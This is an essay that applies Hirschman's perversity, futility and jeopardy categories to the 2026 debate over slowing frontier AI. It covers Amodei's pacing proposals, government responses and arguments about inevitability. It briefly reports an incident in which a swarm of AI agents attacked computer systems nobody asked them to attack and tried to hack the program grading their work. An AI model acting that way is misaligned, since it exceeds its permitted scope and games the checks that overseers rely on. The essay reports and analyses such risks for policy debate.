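# Futility Arguments Against AI Regulation and the Historical Record

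## The dispute over slowing AI

The futility argument against AI regulation is that rules cannot achieve what their supporters want. Its simplest version is that somebody will build the technology whatever regulators decide. It usually comes with two related arguments, that regulation will make the danger worse and that it will sacrifice something more valuable than the safety it provides. All three became prominent in American politics in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down, several of his rivals agreed, and President Trump refused.

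How well futility arguments work depends a good deal on the proposal they target. People on both sides use "slowing AI" for proposals as different as a worldwide halt and a yearly audit.

### Frontier models and compute

Most of the proposals concern frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. Few companies can build them. Developers train a model by running huge amounts of text and other data through specialized chips for weeks or months, while software adjusts the model's internal numbers. The first and largest stage of training is called pretraining.

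Compute, the computing power that developers use to train or run a model, matters here because more of it has dependably produced more capable models. Researchers call this pattern scaling laws, and Amodei (2026) writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that over a decade of evidence supports it.

Since about the summer of 2026, people have worried more about a second driver. AI models now do much of the work of building the next models, a loop researchers call recursive self-improvement. They still need human help to do this, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

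### Regulation, moratorium, pause and pacing

Ordinary regulation allows an activity under certain conditions. Amodei's June 2026 call for mandatory testing of new models, covered in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), is an example. Companies would test their models for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and could continue if the models passed.

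A moratorium is a declared, temporary halt to an activity, whether binding or voluntary. In the AI debate, "pause" nearly always means a moratorium on training models more capable than existing ones. Pacing means slowing the rate at which AI capabilities improve without halting development.

The last word is new and still loose. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter they wrote after OpenAI fired them from its safety staff, credit Wang with coining it. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in operation, and sorts the candidates by mechanism:

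- Input limits put fewer resources, such as compute, into making AI better. They are easy to measure and, Leicht thinks, fairly easy to game.
- Safety gates hold back further development until a company has met a safety standard.
- Speed limits allow only so much progress in a given period.

Leicht also insists that pacing and safety legislation are different, and he seems right. A government could cap the speed of AI progress and demand nothing else of companies, or it could impose strict safety tests without limiting how fast they move. In practice, though, the two overlap, because a safety test that companies must pass before proceeding is effectively a pause if none of them knows how to pass it.

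### The proposals, from 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories, including Elon Musk, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. No leading laboratory announced such a pause.

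Amodei (2026) still thinks slowing AI made little sense in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he says the question was always what anyone would do with the extra months. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so researchers had almost no examples of either behavior to study.

The next collective appeal came in July 2026, when 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for pacing automated AI research. They wanted the option to slow down but did not yet ask anyone to do so. They explained that no company would slow down alone because each company and country is under intense competitive pressure to keep going.

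Amodei went further on September 12, writing that the industry must slow the pace of capability gains for two reasons. First, he believes recursive self-improvement could outrun anyone's ability to understand the resulting systems. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet.

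His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents. Amodei's precedent is banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the bank. Anthropic committed to this step at once, on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult, so they would need government support.
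3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

One company can take the first step alone, but the second requires action by the industry and the third by rival states. Amodei concedes that some steps may be much harder than others. He hoped to gain perhaps a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and to use that time for alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend.

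Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that they agreed with Amodei's concerns, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), and Altman said he would delay OpenAI's stock market listing until at least 2027 for safety reasons. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as supporters. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia designs the leading AI chips, disagreed.

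On November 30 Amodei published a sequel. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so the best-known advocate of slowing down shares a good part of his opponents' case. What he wants is legislation on five principles, which would bind only companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a post in an investor's newsletter, gives the gist of each:

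1. Risk assessment: a company assesses the risks whenever it starts training a frontier model or using one internally, as well as at release, and discloses serious incidents.
2. Testing and auditing: the government or licensed outsiders test models, with power to block a release or even internal training.
3. Embedded evaluators: the arrangement from the September essay becomes compulsory.
4. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement: a company waits for a set period before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
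5. Pacing the frontier: above certain capability thresholds, a company may not train or deploy a model without matching gains in safety and security.

Amodei would let states go further than the federal law in most areas, and would keep companies liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the passage on liability with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but wants more, and regards even the best practice that Anthropic aims for as badly inadequate.

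Anthropic also began applying weaker versions of its own proposals. It put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and improve its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It also adopted a 14-day waiting period before a new frontier model may help build more capable ones. Amodei recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days. Acting alone, his company accepted a wait less than a quarter as long as the one he wants for everyone, which is roughly what the July signatories would have predicted.

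### What governments did

Washington's first response was to reject calls to slow AI. Trump called the warnings exaggerated on September 13 and a hoax the next day. He and House Speaker Mike Johnson both cited competition with China as their reason. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, told the companies to slow down on their own if their unreleased models frightened them.

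Federal law gave regulators little authority over AI safety in any case. Congress had passed no AI safety statute, and an executive order of June 2026 made government review of new models voluntary. That month, however, the White House banned two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because officials feared that users could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar notes that the White House had to use export control law to do this. The administration had therefore already imposed a short, binding halt on one company's best models when it rejected a slowdown in September.

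A little over two weeks after the refusal, on September 29, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's xAI, in whose place the White House now lists SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

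- controls on what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and after deployment;
- an internal team to check that those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- a committee of independent board members to oversee the rest.

Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

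The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the resulting deadlines. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, and the pledges remain voluntary.

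The third of Amodei's steps has made the least progress. During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in a footnote to his sequel. A hotline lets the two governments warn each other but does not limit what either may build.

American states have passed the binding rules. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework published alongside Amodei's June essay, describes several recent state laws that require companies to publish their safety practices, and says this transparency is no longer enough. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They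 will have 72 hours to report a critical incident and face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 goes further and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

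Britain has so far proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The Prime Minister's Office announced on November 30 that Andy Burnham would use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek it.

### How far apart the measures are

| Measure | Legal status | Development time it costs |
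|---|---|---|
| Pause in the 2023 letter | A request, never carried out | At least six months |
| Capability thresholds | Proposed for US federal law | Open-ended, until safety work catches up |
| Waiting period before a model helps build its successor | Proposed at 60 to 90 days; Anthropic observes 14 | Weeks or months per model, for capability research only |
| Annual audits in Illinois | Law, with audits from 2028 | Little or none |
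| Internal teams, auditors and board reviews under the accord | Voluntary | Little or none |
| Published frameworks and incident reports in California and New York | Law | Little or none |
| US–China incident hotline | Arrangement between governments | None |

The objection that China would catch up is clearly strong against a halt that only American companies observe, since competitors could gain ground every month. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. A 90-day wait would equal half of the shorter figure, although the real loss would be smaller because a company could still sell the new model and continue research with older ones. The objection barely applies to the Illinois audit, because training continues while the auditor reads documents and tests controls.

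A worldwide halt is also more vulnerable to cheating than American audits are. It needs every capable developer in every country to comply for as long as it lasts, and one large hidden project could defeat it. Audits of American laboratories remain just as useful if a foreign laboratory escapes an American audit.

Weak measures also have drawbacks. Sacks accused Amodei of seeking rules that would hobble newer rivals, and the cost of an audit fits that accusation better than a halt would. New York's revenue threshold partly addresses the complaint. An audit also causes little delay only while the auditor merely reports. Under Amodei's second principle, a tester could block a company from training a model at all, and the argument about China would then apply again to every week the block lasted.

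## Three kinds of objection and how to tell them apart

The objection about China is one of several that people raise against slowing AI, often without distinguishing between them. The usual way to separate them comes from the economist Albert Hirschman. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), he examined two centuries of attacks on social reform and repeatedly found the same three arguments, which he called perversity, futility and jeopardy.

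### Hirschman's scheme

Hirschman borrowed his periods from the sociologist T. H. Marshall, who in 1949 had described Western citizenship as growing in stages: civil rights in the eighteenth century, the vote in the nineteenth, and the welfare state in the twentieth. Each advance provoked a reaction. In *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, a lecture drawn from the unfinished book, Hirschman (1988) explained why the reactions sounded alike. Opponents of reform lived among people who approved of its goals, so they usually endorsed those goals, sincerely or not, instead of attacking them, and argued that the reform was a bad way to achieve them.

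Perversity is the claim that a reform produces the opposite of its aim. Hirschman's example is the English Poor Laws, which provided public relief and, from 1795, topped up low wages. Critics said that relief rewarded idleness and so created paupers. In 1833 the essayist Edward Bulwer-Lytton called the laws "the arch-creator of distress". In 1834 Parliament sided with the critics and made the workhouse the only form of relief, with conditions harsh enough to deter applicants. Riots followed, and Dickens attacked the workhouses in *Oliver Twist*. Hirschman thought the experience was so bad that it discredited the perversity argument in England for a long time.

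Futility is the claim that a reform changes nothing that matters. Some Italian social scientists of the late nineteenth century used it against democracy. The economist Vilfredo Pareto believed he had found roughly the same pattern of income distribution in every country. Charle (1992) explains in *Albert O. Hirschman, Deux siècles de rhétorique réactionnaire* that the same reasoning was applied to power, which an oligarchy would hold under any political system, so giving everyone the vote would change only the facade. In an East European joke that Hirschman tells to the same effect, man exploits man under capitalism, and under communism it's the other way round. Sunstein (2022) repeats the joke in *The rhetoric of reaction redux*.

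Jeopardy is the claim that a reform, even a desirable one, endangers something precious, typically an earlier reform. English opponents of a wider franchise warned at each extension that it would ruin the constitution and the country's traditional liberties. They pointed to France, which had gone from universal suffrage in 1848 to a Bonapartist dictatorship by 1851. Gustave Le Bon, a French writer on crowd psychology, applied the argument to technology. He thought it fortunate that the masses had gained power only after the invention of mechanical looms, steam power and railways, because under democracy those inventions would have been impossible or would have come only through revolutions and massacres.

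### The three as claims about effects

In the AI debate, futility usually appears as the inevitability argument, that somebody will build the technology anyway. "Backfire" is a plainer word for perversity. Apart from the history, each argument depends on how much harm people should expect with a rule compared with how much they should expect without it.

| Argument | Hirschman's name | Target harm under the rule | Loss elsewhere |
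|---|---|---|---|
| Inevitability | Futility | Unchanged | Not needed for the argument |
| Backfire | Perversity | Greater | Not needed for the argument |
| Jeopardy | Jeopardy | Smaller | Worth more than the reduction in harm |

All three objections depend on a judgment about what would have happened without the rule. The jeopardy argument also requires people to weigh unlike things, which is why Hirschman thought it less generally convincing. People who agree on every fact could still disagree about how many months of American lead a one percent smaller chance of disaster is worth.

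The labels also depend on the reformer's aim. *Jeopardy, Perversity, Futility* (2006), a post on the blog God of the Machine, illustrates this with gun control. Suppose restrictions stop some homeowners from shooting themselves but leave others defenseless against robbers. If the aim was to protect innocent homeowners and the two effects cancel out, the restrictions were futile. If the numbers or the aim were different, the same argument would fall into another category.

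An objection to an AI rule is hard to classify, let alone test, until we settle which harm the rule is supposed to reduce and for whom. Suppose a rule slows American companies down and a Chinese laboratory takes the lead. If the aim was to prevent disasters anywhere in the world, the rule was futile if the Chinese laboratory is just as careful as the American ones, and it backfired if the Chinese laboratory is less careful. If the aim was only to prevent accidents in American laboratories, the rule may well have worked, although American companies lost their lead.

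### Which objections can stand together

Hirschman observed that it is difficult to argue that a reform will be sharply counterproductive and also that it will have no effect, and he thought this was why different critics generally made the two arguments. He was right that the arguments conflict, provided both concern the same rule and the same harm. His view that different critics generally make them seems weaker, since an essay in The New York Review of Books describes opponents of American gun control arguing both that restrictions would increase violence and that they would have essentially no effect on it.

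The blog Waggish treats futility as a fallback position, in which a speaker argues that if welfare doesn't make people poorer and isn't a huge waste of money, it still won't do any good. This retreat is coherent as long as the speaker abandons the first position. It is also coherent to say that a rule will either do nothing or make matters worse, but that claim is weaker than it sounds, since any evidence for one half counts against the other.

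The inevitability and jeopardy arguments conflict less obviously. Someone who believes that nothing can stop AI cannot consistently warn that regulation will deprive humanity of it, because the benefits would come anyway. They can still call regulation pointless and expensive, since a useless rule can waste money and delay products.

The China argument avoids this because its two claims concern different groups of people. On this view, American restraint is futile for the world as a whole, because China will build what America does not, and it harms Americans, because they lose their lead. Both claims can be true, since the world's total can stay the same while one country's share shrinks. *The rhetoric of reaction, extended* (Chater and Loewenstein, 2022) gives a climate example of the first claim, that if one nation burns less fossil fuel, some less scrupulous nation will burn it instead.

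The two halves of the argument limit each other, though. The claim that American restraint is futile holds only if China reaches the same capabilities at about the same time, since otherwise restraint has delayed them worldwide. The claim that the United States would lose by holding back holds only if coming second matters a great deal. A speaker who adds that Chinese AI would be more dangerous than American AI has moved from futility to backfire, because restraint would then leave the world worse off. These arguments don't apply to a slowdown that both countries observe, except as a reason to doubt that they would agree to one or stick to it.

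A critic can argue both backfire and jeopardy, since a rule could increase the danger and also wreck an industry. The critic loses only the concession that the rule would do some good, which is what makes the jeopardy argument sound so reasonable.

### Objections from 2025 and 2026

American officials have mostly made the jeopardy argument. In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to revoke federal policies that "act as barriers to American AI innovation". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, quotes this wording in its account of the turn against regulation. The objection is that the policies put innovation at risk, regardless of whether they made anybody safer.

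Trump made his best-known remark on the subject on September 13, 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown. He told reporters in Ireland that he wanted to keep the American lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). This is also a jeopardy argument, since it treats American primacy as the thing at risk. On the same occasion, he complained that people were "bringing up things that won't happen", which denies that there is a danger to reduce. Hirschman's scheme has no category for this denial, because his reactionaries at least professed to share the reformers' concern. Trump also suggested that winning would help to deal with the risks of AI. If that is true, slowing down would make the risks worse, which is the beginnings of a backfire argument.

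Speaker Mike Johnson gave a clearer example. He told interviewers that day that AI needed "some guardrails", but that losing the edge to China would threaten national security. Two days later he ruled out a moratorium because the country would lose that edge, and said the companies could regulate themselves. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, summarizes a Reuters report of these later remarks. Johnson accepted that AI carried risks and objected to a moratorium because it would hurt the country's position against China, but he did not predict that it would fail to make AI safer.

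Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, calls slowing down "an act of painful self-sabotage" and argues that America would lose both the race to superintelligence and the market for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Leavy thinks China already leads that market, citing three billion downloads of the Chinese model Qwen in six months. Leavy also thinks inspections, release tests and the power to recall a model would keep American companies from catching up. This is still a jeopardy argument, but it is more specific than Trump's version, and a skeptic could check it by asking which of Amodei's rules an open-weight developer could not meet.

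The bluntest statement of the futility objection came from China, where Ma Jihua, a telecom industry expert, told *Global Times* that "no company will actually slow down" and that each wants the others to slow while it keeps running. Ma doubts that companies will slow down, which is different from doubting that it would help if they did. Because this doubt is mostly about voluntary restraint, a law that bound every company would at least partly answer it.

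The same distinction applies to Amodei's remark in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the sequel he published on November 30, that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable". The two words apply at different stages, so he can consistently use both, even though he may seem to be making the mistake Hirschman warned about. "Infeasible" is a futility claim about adoption, meaning that nobody could get a pause adopted and enforced. "Undesirable" means that the results would be bad if somebody did, which could be a backfire or jeopardy claim, depending on the reason behind it.

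Outright backfire claims were harder to find in the September slowdown debate. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun came fairly close when he responded to the debate by warning that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only hamper efforts toward sound global governance of AI. But he was objecting to how Americans talked about AI and competed over it, and did not say that a speed limit would make AI more dangerous.

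One statement fits none of the three kinds. On September 14 Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that his administration already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies (reprinted in Chitwood (2026), *Trump Pours Cold Water on AI Slowdown*). This resembles futility, because new rules would add nothing, but people who make the inevitability argument think nobody can control AI, and Trump was saying that he already did. Perhaps it should be called "redundancy". Anyone who accepts it has conceded that governments can restrain AI companies, which the inevitability argument denies.

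### Attacks on motive

Much of the criticism was about the motives of people who wanted a slowdown. Sacks accused Amodei of wanting to hobble newer rivals. Li Yong, a Chinese trade researcher, told *Global Times* that talk of runaway AI was a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming edge. In his post, Trump described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers that pleased only China.

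Objections about motive don't address a rule's effects, since a company can want a good rule for selfish reasons and a sincere reformer can propose a useless one. Motive matters mostly when the public has to take somebody's word for something, such as what an unreleased model did during testing. A company's financial interest is then a decent reason to ask for independent evidence, but it doesn't show that the company is wrong.

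Hirschman himself speculated about critics' motives. He wondered whether analysts embraced the perverse effect to feel good about themselves, since it made them look clever and everyone else look ignorant. Sunstein similarly suggests that people are more likely to believe what they want to be true, and that some enjoy thinking a reform will fail. Both may be right about the critics' psychology, but it has no bearing on whether the reform will fail.

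"Regulatory capture" means an industry gaining control over the rules or officials that are supposed to restrain it. The objection is particularly hard to classify because it can be an accusation or a prediction. Karpf (2026) uses it both ways in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* When discussing interests, he writes that Amodei's proposals "all benefit Anthropic" and that Amodei's worry, which Karpf believes is genuine, comes second to commercial ambition.

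Karpf then asks who will pay the evaluators whom Amodei wants to embed in each company. If they work inside Anthropic for a fifth of what its employees earn, he expects them to apply for jobs there eventually. If Anthropic's own funders match the salaries, the evaluators' independence is doubtful from the start. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in scandal. This is a futility argument with a mechanism, and people could test it by tracking the evaluators' pay, later careers and reports. Sacks's complaint includes an accusation, but also a prediction that the rules will squeeze out smaller companies. That prediction is a jeopardy argument, because competition would be the valuable thing lost.

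Karpf and Sacks draw opposite conclusions. Karpf wants the government to enforce the rules because he thinks voluntary monitoring does not work without the threat of heavy fines. Sacks told the executives they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. This was mainly a dare, but taken literally it contradicts the inevitability argument, because it assumes that a few companies could decide among themselves whether superintelligence gets built.

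### The reformers' habits

Hirschman sympathized with reformers, but he eventually analyzed their arguments in the same way and found three habits. Reformers assume that all good reforms reinforce one another, announce that disaster is imminent unless people act, and believe that history is on their side. Charle reads these as replies to the reactionary arguments. If reforms support each other and inaction is the greater danger, there is less to fear from jeopardy. If history is moving toward reform anyway, it is resisting reform that is futile.

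Imminent danger is by far the most common of the three among people who want to slow AI. Amodei attached a deadline of six to twelve months to his warning about a swarm of AI agents. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading House Democrat, called for "decisive action now". Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over his fears about AI, said models would soon gain capabilities beyond human control. But such warnings are sometimes right. A review of Hirschman's book in Chronicles, a conservative American magazine, cites Chiang Kai-shek, who failed to carry out land reform in mainland China and ended up in exile on Taiwan.

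The belief that reforms reinforce one another is harder to spot. Amodei comes close to it in his September essay, where he asks for both tighter controls on chip exports to China and an agreement with China. The two might work together if a longer American lead makes it safer to slow down while negotiating. But they might also conflict, since Chinese commentators took the export controls as proof that the slowdown was a plan to hold their country back, which can't have made an agreement more likely. Coxon went further than Amodei. He hoped that Chinese researchers looking at the same problems would reach the same conclusion, and thought it "should be easy to cooperate" on slowing down.

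Coxon's hope also draws a little on the third habit, the idea that events are pushing everyone the right way. Advocates of slowing AI don't use this idea much because their opponents already do. AI Now Institute describes a "common sense" about AI that gives the technology a momentum of its own and makes its present course look inevitable. The futility argument Hirschman described was conservative and held that societies never really change, so reform is a waste of effort. The inevitability argument about AI starts from the belief that everything is about to change and nobody can prevent it. Both lead to the conclusion that a rule will make no difference, which is why they share a row in the table above. But the AI version is much closer in spirit to the old progressive faith in the march of history. Karpf, who wants more regulation, rejects the inevitability argument outright and writes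 that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable.

### What a label proves

An argument that fits one of Hirschman's patterns can still be right, as his critics have pointed out since the book appeared. Dunn (1991), in *A New Book by Albert Hirschman*, notes that the three arguments are easy to misapply but "may sometimes convey warnings of the greatest practical urgency". He also thinks Hirschman misclassified his first case, Edmund Burke's 1790 prediction that the French Revolution would end in oligarchy. Hirschman counts this as perversity, with liberty producing tyranny. Dunn thinks Burke mainly feared that a democratic rebuilding of the state would destroy existing civil rights, which is jeopardy. Either way, Dunn points out, Burke was right in the short term.

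In a 1992 article in the magazine *Le Débat*, the French sociologist Raymond Boudon challenged Hirschman's scheme by asking in the title whether rhetoric is reactionary. Boudon had written a book on perverse effects that Hirschman recommended in his lecture as a broad survey. Hirschman replied in the same issue, and drew on that reply when he returned to his own book in *The Rhetoric of Reaction — Two Years Later* (Hirschman, 1993). Boudon's question is a fair one to ask of the whole scheme, because people of any political view can use the same forms of argument. A socialist, for example, can argue that a tax cut will backfire, and might be right.

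Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, is friendlier to Hirschman. He wrote to defend nudges, which are small interventions such as reminders and default settings that steer people without forcing them, and he found all three arguments in the attacks on them. But he doesn't think that labeling an objection this way refutes it. He says some nudges do nothing, some compromise other values, and a few make the problem worse. One criticism he cites is that automatic enrollment in American workplace pensions brings in more savers but can reduce total savings. If the default contribution is only 3 percent of pay, many people may save less than they would have chosen to. Sunstein wants experiments to settle such questions and thinks the debates would then calm down.

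Nick Chater and George Loewenstein, two of the critics Sunstein had in mind, had argued that nudges distract attention from taxes, regulation and other large reforms. They found it paradoxical to be called reactionary by someone defending the smaller measure. Pointing out that a solution backfires, they replied, is "not reactionary when it is true". Karpf is in much the same position on AI, because he expects voluntary monitoring to be futile and wants something stronger.

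Hirschman granted in 1988 that perverse effects "do show up here and there", and in his book he aimed only to create a presumption that the standard reasoning is often faulty. He based that presumption on how routinely people apply the reasoning to very different situations. Such repetition is weak evidence even for a presumption. People might repeat a warning for two hundred years because it is a cliché or because reforms keep failing in the same way, and only a count of how often the warning came true would show which.

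Hirschman did check one case himself, a 1936 land reform in Colombia that was supposed to turn tenants into owners. Most local accounts held that it had led landlords to evict them instead. Hirschman went through the record and concluded that these accounts were unjust and that the law had done a fair amount of good. He also expected true backfires to be uncommon, because governments mostly make policy in small, repeated steps and so can notice when a measure is doing harm and correct it. This reasoning is reassuring about a measure like the annual audits in Illinois, which the state can revise after a bad year, but much less so about a worldwide pause, which no government has tried and which might not get a second attempt.

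## The argument that someone will build it anyway

If AI will arrive whatever governments do, a worldwide pause would achieve nothing, so nobody needs to worry about getting one right the first time. People reach this conclusion in three ways. Some think technology follows a fixed course. Others think those who adopt a useful technology outcompete those who refuse it. The most modest argument is that if a single company or country abstains, another will take its place. Evidence for one of these claims often does not support the others.

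### A fixed course

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by a logic of its own and shapes society more than society shapes it. The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the entire economy, defend an unusually strong version in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order, whatever it chooses now.

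Their main evidence is that different inventors often arrive at the same thing at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France separately discovered the modern way of smelting aluminum in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues add that OpenAI trained GPT-4 only about two years after enough computing power for it became available. They also point to similar developments in societies that had no contact with each other. When Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax collectors and a standing army, much as the Spanish did.

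Coincidences like these show that the world rarely depends on one inventor. Without Hall, the world would still have had Héroult's process. These coincidences are much weaker evidence about whether restrictions can work, because nobody was trying to stop either man. For that, we need cases in which somebody imposed a restriction.

Luke Drago, a co-founder of Workshop Labs, also disputes the evidence from isolated societies in *Technocalvinism*. He notes that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. The ancient Greeks built a mechanical computer to track the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. A determinist can answer that wheels and computers reached everyone in the end. Drago expects this answer and calls it unfalsifiable because "in the end" has no date. At the very least,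 a theory that allows a gap of some fifteen centuries is of little use to a regulator considering a 90-day waiting period.

### Competition

Allan Dafoe, who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, gave a more careful account in a 2015 paper on technological determinism and restated it in a 2025 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours. He argues that military and economic competition "forces us through" the door that technology opens, contrary to the old reply to determinists that nobody has to walk through it. When one group adopts something that makes it richer or stronger, its neighbors must follow or lose resources to it, whether or not anyone likes the result. Dafoe points out that farming spread even though it probably made the median person less healthy for a long stretch of history.

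Dafoe's best example is Japan. As he tells it, the Tokugawa shoguns gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until Japan had lost the skill. The policy lasted roughly two hundred years. Then in 1853 Commodore Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships and heavy cannon, demanded trade, and promised to return with more ships. After fifteen years of upheaval, Japan set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

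Competition prevailed, but only after two centuries. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, suggested that Japan had that much time because it was surrounded by sea, and that a country on the steppes of Asia would have had far less freedom. Dafoe's mechanism therefore depends on certain conditions, unlike the stream in the valley. The technology must give its adopter a real advantage, and rivals must be close and hostile enough to make refusing it dangerous. Dafoe grants that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, but he thinks fear of falling behind an adversary still influences governments.

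He also allows for another kind of failure, in which a society outcompetes its rivals but cannot sustain itself in its environment. Something similar could apply to AI. A system that its owners could not control would be a poor competitive asset, so whether competition favors building it depends on how dangerous it is. People who want to slow AI disagree with those who don't about how great that danger is.

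### Replacement

A company making the replaceability argument says that if it stops, somebody else will do the same work. This argument doesn't depend on a theory of history. Barnett and colleagues say they can either hasten full automation or wait for others to start it without them. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July used a milder form of the argument to explain why no company would slow down alone. The argument is mainly a reason to prefer laws to individual restraint, at least when the replacement would be in the same country.

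Drago doubts that the people who build AI are easy to replace. He cites Meta's offer of a billion dollars to one researcher, who turned it down until the company reportedly added another half billion. Employers don't pay that much for people they can easily replace. But the price mostly reflects how much one researcher affects which company leads, and is weaker evidence about whether anyone builds the technology.

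Mechanize's essay ends with a job advertisement that invites software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". Drago thinks this undermines the essay's claim of inevitability, because nobody needs to work for an outcome that is certain. That is a little unfair, since Barnett and colleagues say that the outcome is fixed but its date is not, and more engineers could bring the date forward. But by the same reasoning, engineers who refuse to join can delay the outcome, and so can a law that limits what engineers may build.

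### From "eventually" to "no difference"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009) proposes the technological completion conjecture. It holds that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". On this view, even when nobody funds a line of research, general advances in instruments and understanding keep making it easier, until a tiny effort is enough or somebody reaches the same capability by an indirect route.

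The conjecture's condition concerns research in general. Physics, chipmaking and neuroscience would continue under a moratorium on frontier AI, so the conjecture would still imply that somebody eventually gets the capability. It would not imply this if civilization permanently collapsed, because research would stop.

Bostrom names two ways in which the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to develop, however long people try. Or people might be able to develop one but never do so, even though science continues. A successful permanent ban would be an example. So a critic can't use the conjecture to prove that no ban could last, because the conjecture already assumes that none could.

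Suppose the conjecture is true anyway. To conclude that regulation achieves nothing, a critic needs four premises:

1. Somebody will build the technology eventually.
2. They will build it at about the same time as they would have without the rule.
3. They will build it in the same form, with the same dangers.
4. The builders will be the same people, or people who take just as much care.

Bostrom's conjecture supports only the first of these. He says that what happens once humanity has a capability may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, the laws and culture around them, and chance, and that people may not use the capability at all. He also remarks that we may have no idea where a traveler will be after one hour, yet know that she will have reached her destination after five. Regulators mostly care about the near term, which in this analogy is harder to predict than the eventual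 outcome.

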